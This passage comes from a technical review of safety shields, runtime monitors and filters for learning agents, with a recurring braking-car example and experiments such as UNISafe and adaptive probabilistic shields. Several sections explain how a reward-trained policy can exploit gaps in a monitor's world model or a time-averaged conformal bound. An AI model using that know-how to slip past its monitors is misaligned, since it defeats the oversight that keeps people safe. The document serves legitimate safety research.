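| 0.001 | 10.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 32 steps |
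| 0.00001 | 101 steps |

The paper also offers a simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ). Planning ten times further ahead requires a worst-case error about a hundred times smaller.

A single transition that the model omits entirely is enough to raise δ to 1. When the car brakes for half a second from 20 m/s with 40 metres of clear road ahead, the model assigns probability 1 to its slowing to 16 m/s. On the wet road, the car always slows only to 18 m/s. The predicted and actual distributions have no outcome in common, so the safe horizon falls to 1.1 steps, even if the model is perfect everywhere else. If this were the only mistake among 100,000 combinations of state and action, the average error would be 0.001%.

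An omitted event shortens the safe horizon less if it happens only sometimes. If a tyre bursts in one stop out of 1,000 and the model is otherwise right, δ is 0.001 and the horizon is back at 10.6 steps. But ε measures lost reward, not the accident rate, so a model can stay within the tolerance and still omit a rare catastrophe that barely affects the reward. Conversely, a model with a safe horizon of 1.1 steps has no guarantee beyond that point, but it may be much harder to exploit than the formula implies, because the formula covers the worst pair of models with a given error.

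The formula takes δ as given, and finding it is the harder task.

### Shields built from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a probabilistic shield for an environment with unknown transition probabilities. The method samples every action in every state many times, counts how often each next state follows, and turns each count into a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. For example, if 10 samples out of 100 end in a crash, the 95% range runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 crashes in 10,000 samples, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%.

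The shield treats these ranges as a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary picks whichever probabilities within the ranges are worst for it. Let β(s) be the worst-case risk of ever breaking the safety rule from state s. It is 1 if the rule is already broken. Otherwise

β(s) = min over actions a of [max over allowed probabilities of the average β(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. This is the worst-case, or robust, Bellman operator. Applying it repeatedly until the numbers settle gives the risk that remains even if the agent acts as safely as possible.

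The agent starts with a violation budget, the total risk the designer permits. Before each action, it assigns a remaining budget to every state that could come next. Each state must receive at least its β, so a state where the rule is broken needs a budget of 1. The worst-case average of the assigned budgets cannot exceed the current budget.

A risk budget keeps risk from accumulating as it did in the example Könighofer and colleagues described, where an agent took an action with a 10% chance of disaster four times under a 10% limit. With a budget of 10%, the first attempt uses all of it, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the agent has to avoid all risk from then on. If the designer had estimated the 10% from 100 samples, the shield would have to assume a risk of 18%. It would then let the agent take the action with a probability of at most about 57%, and otherwise require a safe alternative.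 With 10,000 samples, that limit rises to about 94%, so more data leads the shield to refuse fewer safe choices.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every range contains its true probability, every policy the shield permits keeps the real risk within the limit. They also prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the ranges. For the first result to hold with 95% confidence, a designer needs 95% confidence that all the ranges are right at once. In an environment with 1,000 possible transitions, the designer would set each range at 99.995% confidence, which makes the ranges wider.

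The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. One shield used the true transition probabilities. Another used point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact. Two used ranges of probabilities, one with prior knowledge of which transitions were possible and one without.

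With small and moderate samples, the shields built on point estimates frequently failed to meet the required safety level, although the agents using them often earned high rewards. The selection effect probably contributed, since the shield selects the action with the lowest estimated risk. The shields built on ranges met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety. As the samples grew, the rewards approached those earned with the shield built on the true probabilities.

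Each evaluation ran for only 15 episodes, with three random seeds, so the experiments would reveal frequent violations but not rare ones. The assurance about rare violations comes from the theorem. The samples also came from a simulator, which let the researchers try every action in every state. If a simulator's physics is wrong, the ranges will describe the real system badly even though they are accurate for the simulator.

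### What sampling cannot bound

Samples can never prove that a transition is impossible. If an event never occurs in 20,000 samples, the 95% range for its probability still extends to about 0.02%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the common workaround of assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. This minimum has to come from outside the data. If it is one in a thousand and an action has led to the same state every time, about 3,700 samples are enough to rule out any other outcome. If it is one in a million, that takes 3.7 million samples for each state and action.

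Merged states cause a worse problem. Suppose the car's model doesn't distinguish dry road from wet, and 1% of the data come from wet road. An emergency stop fails half the time on wet road and never on dry. From 10,000 samples, the engineers estimate a failure rate of 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, adds a margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

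so they conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1.9%. A policy that seeks out wet road fails 50% of the time, more than 25 times the limit.

More data from the same mix of roads would make the upper limit more misleading. With a million samples, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, while the policy would fail on the wet road as often as before. The inequality is correct, but it assumes that future stops come from the same mix of roads as the recorded ones. Standard conformal methods make a slightly weaker version of this assumption. The limit becomes false once wet road makes up more than about 4% of the policy's driving.

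A robust shield has the same problem, because its guarantee requires the true probabilities to lie inside the learned ranges. For the merged road, the method used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would give a range from about 0.4% to 0.7%. But the merged road has no single true probability, because the risk is 50% when the road is wet and zero when it is dry, and the policy can influence which applies.

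If the engineers recorded the road surface, they already have the data they need. About 100 of the 10,000 stops were on wet road, and about 50 of those failed. Analyzing the wet stops separately gives an upper limit of about 64% on their failure rate, so any sensible shield would keep the car off wet road. If nobody knows which variable is missing, the only sound choice is a range wide enough to include both the wet and dry failure rates. But a shield that allowed for a 50% risk of failure on every road would hardly let the car drive at all.

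### Limits on disturbances

Control engineers often write the possible error into the model. They describe the next state as f(x, u) + w, where f is the designer's equation for state x and control u, and w is a disturbance that can take any value within stated limits. Reachability analysis then computes all the states the system could be in at each step under any allowed disturbance. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for the steps computed. A barrier function can also establish safety under these disturbances by requiring the safety margin to stay positive after subtracting the worst effect a disturbance could have.

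A large enough disturbance limit can even cover a variable that the model leaves out. For example, if the model omits the road surface, the monitor can assume wet-road braking everywhere. However, the monitor quickly becomes more restrictive as the limit widens.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Clear road required at 20 m/s | Top speed with 40 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 25 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 29 m | 24 m/s |
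| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 22 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 18 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 13 m/s |

On a dry road, every row below the first makes the monitor refuse speeds at which the car could stop in time.

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, derive part of the limit on the model's error from data. They fit a statistical model to recorded steps of the system, and this model supplies an error limit at every point, which is wider where data are sparse. They then divide the possible states into cells and predict where an action could take the system from anywhere in a cell. They widen that region by the error limit, allow for random noise, and calculate upper and lower limits on the chance of moving from each cell to every other cell. The shield removes any action whose worst-case risk reaches 5%, as long as the cell has a safer action left.

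A test of the method used a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 35 modes of operation and 125,000 data points for each mode. The satellite had to keep enough power and avoid spinning its reaction wheels too fast. Without the shield, all 1,000 satellites with randomly chosen modes failed before completing ten orbits, while none failed with it.

The guarantee was much more modest than this result, covering only the next two one-minute steps. Even then, the researchers found no action they could verify as safe in 20.4% of the 51,450 cells. When they required safety at all times, they couldn't verify any action in any cell. Reed and Lahijanian think the choice of variables is the likely reason, since the model included how fast the wheels were spinning but not in which direction. In this case, the missing variable reduced performance rather than safety, because the shield treated what it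 couldn't predict as risk.

The method still depends on two limits that do not come from the data, one on the noise and one on how sharply the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. If engineers fitted such a model to thousands of dry stops and set the noise limit to match, they would get the same small error for braking from 20 m/s on the wet stretch as on a dry one. The satellite's data and the final test also came from the same simulator, so the test could not reveal the simulator's mistakes.

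Some worst-case limits cover only errors in the monitor's calculations. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that predicts the safety margin one control period ahead with a polynomial, much as the monitor of Haroon and colleagues did. It then subtracts the largest error the polynomial could make anywhere in a set region of states, and hands over to the backup controller if the result is zero or less. The backup also takes over whenever the system could leave the region within one period, because the error limit doesn't hold outside it. This avoids the circularity described at the start. In a detailed simulation of a small power grid, the design kept the system safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network controlling it.

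*State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) deals with errors in a learned barrier function by requiring that, from every state in the safe set, some control can bring the system at least a fixed distance inside the boundary. A learned approximation then remains valid if its error is small enough. A larger distance allows larger errors but leaves a smaller safe set.

Both methods start from equations of motion that the designer trusts, so neither would correct the wrong braking figure on the wet road.

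### Conformance testing

Conformance testing compares the model's predictions with the real system's behaviour. Engineers carry out manoeuvres and check that every recorded state falls inside the set that the model predicted. If one falls outside, the model is unsound, so they widen its limits or add a variable and test again. A stop that takes 27 metres when the model predicted at most 25 reveals an error even on an empty track, so engineers can find such errors without waiting for an accident.

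Suppose the car's measured braking on a dry track varies between 7.6 and 8.3 m/s². The engineers lower the model's braking figure from 8 to 7.5 m/s², and every later dry stop conforms to the model. At 20 m/s, the monitor now requires about 27 metres of clear road, less than two metres more than before. On the wet stretch, the model still underestimates the stopping distance by 23 metres.

Passing such tests gives only a statistical limit. If 1,000 randomly chosen stops all conform, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of similar stops would not. But a policy can make nonconforming stops more common, as with the merged road.

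Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that adversarial testing and simulations with randomized conditions can support stronger bounds on the model's error. For example, an optimizer could search for manoeuvres where the prediction and the measurement differ most. A strong search that finds no large difference is better evidence than the same number of random tests, because a trained policy is also the product of a search. But the search can vary only the conditions included in the test. If every test takes place on a dry track, trying all combinations of speed, steering and braking will not show how water affects the vehicle.

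### Restricting where the system operates

When a designer can't make the model cover some condition, they can keep the system out of it. For example, they could bar the car from wet roads. If only 1% of trips involve a wet road, this may limit the car much less than assuming wet-road braking everywhere. The restriction cancels those trips and leaves the rest at full speed, whereas the braking assumption makes the car about 29% slower on every road whenever it has 40 metres clear. The restriction still rules out some safe actions, since the car could cross the wet stretch safely if it went slowly enough.

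The restriction works only if something detects the condition, so it replaces an assumption about braking with an assumption about a sensor. If the sensor misses one wet stretch in 50, the gap in the monitor's model shrinks to the missed stretches, but a policy that earns more reward on one of them can still learn to drive there. Restrictions on quantities the monitor already measures reliably, such as speed or altitude, are safer. Damare and colleagues' region is one such restriction.

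The designer can also restrict how long the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. This limits how far conditions can drift from those the model describes. They consider such drift likely because using powerful AI will create new situations. A time limit does not protect against a gap that the policy can exploit on the first day.

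### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this form to highly capable AI systems. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model need not be learned. It should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate it. This is the soundness condition for a shield's abstraction, applied to much larger systems.

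Proponents of bounding a model's error before deployment compare it to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is most convincing where the science is as well understood as the loads on a bridge.

The main objection is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says of the three components that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". For example, a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove each sequence harmless to humans would require knowledge of biology that nobody has. Similarly, a proof that treats a computer's approximate numbers as exact can be irrelevant to the program that actually runs, and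 Feldt's brake programs exploited a gap between arithmetic on paper and in a machine. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is also sceptical that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be incomplete and still sound. Predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, rather than its exact value, can be enough for a safety proof. In Ammann's example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating the body. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

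Someone also has to decide which harms the test includes. It might rule out viruses that enter human cells, but a DNA sequence can code for a toxin without making any virus. A proof based on the test would guarantee nothing about the toxin unless the specification and the world model covered it.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a way to avoid most of the biology. The machine would make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. This restriction on operation would also block every harmless sequence that the board hasn't yet approved. It makes the proof much easier, because the verifier only has to show that the machine follows the list, but the safety of the sequences then depends on the board's judgement.

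One critic in the same discussion, who had attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the original paper, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The critic also argued that if the guarantee were real, there would be no point in monitoring the system for unexpected behaviour. This argument is weak because every guarantee in this field depends on a condition about the world, and monitoring can check whether that condition still holds. It is fairer as a complaint about the word "guaranteed". Another critic asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology, which a system would need if it had to avoid manipulating people. Ammann's essay largely concedes this point. It recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says it is not promising for chatbots.

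The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is a British government programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It has changed considerably since it began in 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann's updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), £18 million went instead to software tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs.

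ARIA also made cybersecurity its first priority and dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although the first-phase projects continued. Ammann, now director, writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, so they don't settle whether the world-model objection is right. They do postpone its hardest test, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it, and engineers can describe both much more exactly than a road or a human body. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems,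 one of them a crewed helicopter.

Better AI provers will reduce the verifier's work, but they cannot establish whether the statement they prove describes the real system. Dalrymple argued in the interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of the cases the specification describes, but an agent rewarded for proofs can still benefit from a property that nobody specified, just as a car benefits from a road surface that nobody modelled. Ammann accepts in the thesis that trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and makes tools for auditing them one of the programme's goals. Ammann intends to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

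## Detecting and correcting model error during operation

Before deployment, engineers can bound a model's error only for the conditions they anticipated. During operation, the monitor predicts each action's effect and then receives data on the actual effect, so it can look for evidence that its model is wrong. Researchers have built monitors that respond to three kinds of evidence: a transition that a verified model rules out, disagreement among several learned models, and a gap between predicted and observed states.

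### Observations that contradict a verified model

A single observed transition that the model rules out proves the model unsound. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, check for such transitions with an algorithm called ModelPlex. It derives two tests from a control program, a set of differential equations for the physical motion, and a proof that the program keeps the system safe if the motion follows the equations. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers a proposed action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the equations allow the change from one state to the next after an action. Suppose that, in the model, full braking slows the car at 8 m/s². Half a second of full braking should then slow it from 20 m/s to 16. If it slows only to 18, the model monitor's test fails.

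A failed test shows that the model is wrong but doesn't supply a better one, so Fulton and Platzer start with several models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining model, and after each step the algorithm removes any model that the observation contradicts. Engineers can generate the set by editing an initial model and its proof together, for instance by adding a disturbance to the equations or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the starting models is accurate.

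They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. An unknown factor scaled the car's response to its controls. The factor varied between episodes but stayed constant within each one. In 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes and earned more reward than an earlier method by the same researchers, which had 204 crashes.

Suppose the braking car starts with two models, one with braking of 8 m/s² everywhere and one with 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it first has to keep 50 metres clear. A single hard stop on a dry road rules out the 4 m/s² model, after which the car needs only 25 metres. If the road later becomes wet, the car has already discarded the model it needs. The theorem doesn't cover this trip, because neither model was accurate throughout. Dry stops would never rule out a sound model that allows any braking between 4 and 8 m/s², but with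 that model the car would always have to keep 50 metres clear at this speed.

In another simulation, the car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crossing. The algorithm restored the full set of models at the start of each stage. The braking car could also restore its full set wherever the road surface might change, if it could identify those places.

Observations may also contradict every model in the set. In the published pseudocode, all actions are then available because no model remains to restrict them, which is the paradise state again. The theorem excludes this case by assuming an accurate model, so a designer who isn't sure of that assumption has to add a fallback.

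The models must also predict different results for something the agent actually does. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², it slows the same way on both surfaces, so the braking rules out neither model. An active version of the algorithm sometimes prioritizes safe actions that would distinguish the models. Fulton and Platzer prove that it eventually eliminates every wrong model if such an action is available in every state. For the car, this action would be a hard test brake on an empty stretch of road. Training a policy to arrive early does not encourage this test. Without it, the first contradiction on the wet road comes half a second into the emergency stop, when the car is travelling at 18 m/s and needs 40.5 metres to stop but has only 15.5 left.

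### Disagreement among learned models

A learned world model produces a prediction for any action, however unfamiliar the situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of a region it never enters in the training data. The world model predicts that if the car drives in, it will jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

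Their filter, UNISafe, trains several neural networks to predict the next latent, each from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to diverge where they have little. Each one predicts a bell curve instead of a single value, and the filter measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. The second term removes the randomness that all the networks expect, such as sensor noise. If u exceeds a threshold, UNISafe counts the situation as a failure, just like a collision, and computes the safety value V with these extra failures included. It can therefore steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations in advance.

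In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

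UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter. The last row shows why it subtracts the noise. The cruder score, which does not, was slightly safer but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The conditions favoured all these filters, because their world model was trained on 3,000 runs by the same policy they later supervised. A policy that kept learning could start to behave in ways those runs did not cover.

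UNISafe also depends on a well-chosen threshold. In a simpler test with a simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognized from 95% to 43%. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 recorded runs that had ended in collapse, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation looks familiar. Their networks all learn from the same data, so if the data leave something out, the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

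### The gap between prediction and observation

*When World Models Lie*, published in September 2026, demonstrates this weakness with a slippery road. A world model learned to predict a simulated car's motion from images of 1,500 runs at normal speed. The researchers then added a zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across positions and headings, there was no noticeable difference in the score between the slippery zone and the rest of the road, probably because all the networks had learned the normal speed.

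Another filter, ACoFi, compares its estimate of an action's safety with a revised estimate one step later. Both estimates came from the same faulty world model, so they were consistent with each other. ACoFi's warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and this car crashed too.

The gap between the predicted latent and the one inferred from the next image, by contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The researchers built a filter around this gap. It considers every latent within a distance q of the prediction ẑ, where q depends on the recent gaps, and uses the lowest safety value it finds there:

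V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When the model has been predicting well, q is small and V̄ is close to the usual value. When predictions go wrong, q grows, V̄ falls and the fallback policy takes over sooner. In the slippery zone, this filter intervened in time and steered the car round the obstacle.

The slippery zone changed the car's speed immediately, so the model error was detectable before the car was in danger. The filter would not have protected the car on the wet road, where the model's predictions first fail only during the emergency stop.

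A disagreement score can reveal danger before the agent acts, but it may miss an error that all the networks share. The prediction gap reveals such an error only after a prediction has failed, so it helps only if the system can survive the first mistake.

### Tests on robot arms

The researchers also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under normal conditions, the gap-based filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. The researchers then made the world model less accurate by halving or doubling the time step it assumed or by feeding it images two or four steps old.

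Under these shifted conditions, the gap-based filter completed the most tasks safely and failed much less often than ACoFi or a filter that didn't adapt. UNISafe failed even less often, but it left many more tasks unfinished. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback policy took over repeatedly until the arm stalled. *When World Models Lie* argues that failing a task is worse than leaving it unfinished because a failure cannot be undone. By that standard, UNISafe was the safest filter, though the arm stalled too often to be much use.

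A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the throws that would have missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the gap-based filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued few. When the images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the gap-based one. The researchers suggest that UNISafe's networks disagreed little because old images still look familiar. The gap-based filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of 67.

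None of these task policies had trained with the filter. The simulated arm with the globe used a policy trained on 600 recorded runs, and the real arm replayed fixed actions. The policy for the block task learned by reinforcement, but without the filter. The experiments therefore show how the filters cope with ordinary model errors, but not what a policy would learn if it trained with them. UNISafe interrupts a policy wherever the filter's networks make conflicting predictions. If interruptions reduced reward, training would probably favour situations where the networks make the same prediction, including any where they make the same wrong prediction. To find out whether this had happened, a tester would need to compare the policy with a reference policy.

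### Conformal prediction

Each of these filters needs a rule for when a score is too high. Both UNISafe and the gap-based filter use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers measure the model's error in 99 emergency stops. If the next stop is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This holds however bad the model is, since a worse model produces a larger limit.

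UNISafe sets its threshold in this way, using runs similar to its training data. The guarantee limits false alarms, because situations like those in the data will rarely exceed the threshold, but it doesn't limit how many wrong predictions go unnoticed.

Exchangeability fails when a policy changes where it drives. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, avoids the assumption by correcting itself as data arrive. In the gap-based filter, a step is uncovered if the real gap turns out larger than q. The designer picks a target share α of uncovered steps, and after each step the filter updates a working value:

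α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the step was uncovered and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The filter then sets q so that roughly a share α_{t+1} of the past gaps lie above it. In the simulated arm experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each uncovered step lowered the working value by 0.04, which widened the search, and each covered step raised it by 0.01. Four covered steps cancel one uncovered step, so in the long run about one step in five is uncovered, whatever the data look like.

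The filter also puts a ceiling on q, because a very wide search would include latents that correspond to nothing real. The researchers used 100 calibration runs to choose this ceiling. In a new run of the same kind, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the gaps should exceed it. Their theorem adds the two allowances together and includes a term for the time the filter takes to adjust. With 95% confidence, the share of uncovered steps in a run of T steps is at most

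0.2 + 0.1 + (0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05·T).

Over 100 steps, the last term is 0.85/5 = 0.17 and the total is 0.47, so the theorem allows up to 47 uncovered steps. Longer runs lower this limit, but never below 30%. For the real arm, the researchers used looser calibration settings, and the same calculation gives a limit of 62 uncovered steps in 100, with 75% confidence. The filter may do much better in practice, and an uncovered step isn't necessarily dangerous.

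The bigger weakness is that the theorem limits only an average over time. A filter that makes q enormous on four steps out of five and zero on the fifth would meet the 20% target with any model at all. Suppose a car's trip takes 100 steps, ten of them in a slippery zone. A filter could be wrong on all ten and right on the other 90, leaving only 10% of the steps uncovered, well within the limit. If the zone lies on a faster route, training can teach the policy to drive through it on every trip. The bound still holds, even though the policy now influences which steps are uncovered and those are the steps where an error is most likely to cause a crash.

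The filter also reacts more slowly after a long uneventful stretch. Suppose it has recorded 50 small gaps and its working value is at the target of 0.2. If the gaps then become large, the update rule can leave the next four steps uncovered before q reaches the size of the new gaps. The filter reacts faster with little history, and in the slippery-road experiment the car entered the zone after only ten steps, so a route with a long, predictable approach to a hazard would be a harder test.

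The ceiling on q still relies on exchangeability. *When World Models Lie* notes that the filter can violate this assumption, because its interventions produce recovery manoeuvres that the calibration runs may not contain. A policy that changes during training can also violate it. The paper describes the method as reactive and claims no formal safety guarantee for it.

### Monitors that learn from the agent's experience

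A monitor can use new data to correct its model instead of becoming more cautious. The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues, which can mistakenly merge states as described earlier, does this throughout training. They prove that the shield keeps any policy safe once the learned model abstracts the real system. The learning algorithm will find such a model if its data include a particular set of action sequences.

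Waga and colleagues point out that the data may never include this set, because the shield blocks some of the actions needed to produce it. They argue that the shield is still safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores every action the shield permits, in episodes long enough to reach every state. The model will then be right about everything the agent is allowed to do. But a policy trained for reward usually explores less as it improves, so this condition is hard to meet.

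The dynamic shield permits actions it has no data on, since blocking them would prevent the agent from learning. Its game sends each such action to an extra state that always counts as safe. The agent therefore usually has to make a mistake before the shield can prevent similar ones. Even so, in a car-racing game, the shield reduced training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% compared with unshielded training.

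That method assumes that the actions of the agent and its surroundings together determine what happens next. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption and learns a probabilistic model, rebuilding the shield after every 1,000 episodes. During training, the shield treats an untried action as leaving the agent's safety unchanged. For the final shield, the paper proposes the opposite assumption, that any untried action breaks the safety rule. The lenient assumption makes sense only where accidents in training do little harm, as in a simulator.

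Tappler and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles. In a medium-sized grid where the direct route ran past the pits, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest grids of this type, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. Where the best routes ran farther from the pits, the shield made hardly any difference. At the start of training in the first type of grid, shielded agents kept falling into pits, as unshielded agents did, because the shield had no data to learn from yet. Results also varied widely between runs in the largest of these grids, which they suspect was because some learned models missed relevant dangers.

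A shield can instead start out cautious and permit more actions as its uncertainty shrinks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* takes this approach. Its recovery check is like a Simplex module's but also accounts for the model's uncertainty. The safety proof requires accurate uncertainty estimates, so it does not cover the early violations mentioned above.

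The policy in this method trains in the same learned model that the shield uses to check its actions. This avoids real accidents during training, but an error in the model can cause a dangerous action to be both rewarded in training and classified as safe by the shield. On a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed safe but the backup controller controlled it throughout.

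### How the shield and the policy shape the data

A monitor that learns from experience gets data only about what the agent does, which depends on which actions the shield permits and which of those the policy chooses. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) examines the resulting feedback. Its shield starts with a list of possible transitions and learns their probabilities from the agent's experience. Like the robust shields built from samples, it gives each probability a range and assumes the worst value within it. It permits an action if the estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the one with the lowest estimated risk and any others within one percentage point of that risk.

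Suppose the car has used one route 10,000 times and had an accident on 3% of the trips. The 95% range for the true risk ends at about 3.4%, so a shield with a 5% limit permits the route. Another route has a true risk of only 1%, but the car has used it just 50 times, without an accident. The 95% range for this route extends to about 7%, so the shield blocks it even though it is safer. Another 22 trips without an accident would bring the top of its range below the limit, but the car can't make them while the shield blocks the route. Every trip on the permitted route, however, narrows that route's range.

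Something similar happened in a simulated task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane. Early in training, the agent found an imperfect way to do this. The agent kept returning to the states that earned reward, so the shield's estimates for those states became more precise, and they looked safer than states the agent had rarely visited. The shield later forced the agent to keep to this route, even though an unexplored alternative might have been safer. Under the study's default settings, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

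Rebuilding the shield more often did not always make the final policies safer. In the aircraft task, 12.9% of their episodes were unsafe with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. In another task, where the agent had to pass checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it, the shorter interval was safer, with 0.0% of episodes unsafe compared with 8.2%. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best for every environment.

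The aircraft policy's preference for reward affected what the shield later permitted, though the policy wasn't necessarily targeting the shield's errors. An agent that ignored the shield would also return to rewarding states, and these visits alone would make the shield's estimates of those states more precise. With a fixed monitor, a policy can only search for errors that already exist, but with a learning monitor, its choices also determine which errors get corrected.

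The study's remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps, when it picks at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. When the researchers restricted these random choices to permitted actions, agents eventually stopped exploring new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five environments they missed better routes. The remedy works by taking the risks that the shield exists to prevent, which is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify with a real aircraft.

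Adaptive shields can still be much safer than no shield. In the gravity task, policies were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with an adaptive shield. The rate was similar, 4.5%, with a shield that was given the true probabilities, but policies earned more than twice as much reward as with the adaptive shield. Having to learn the model therefore hurt performance mostly by making the shield too cautious.

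More data cannot correct a lookahead that is too short. In one environment, the agent chose between two 100-step roads. One was safe, while the other gave more reward but carried a small risk at every step. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, it allowed the risky road, and the final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, they were never unsafe.

Designers can deliberately fill some of the gaps in the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* trains its safety estimates on a mixture of actions from the safety policy and the task policy. When a real robot arm had to pick up a bag without spilling the contents, it succeeded safely 80% of the time with the new filter, compared with 38% with an earlier one. Some of this improvement probably came from the new filter's smoother interventions. The method requires the task policy in advance,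 so if the policy keeps learning, its new actions may again fall outside the data.

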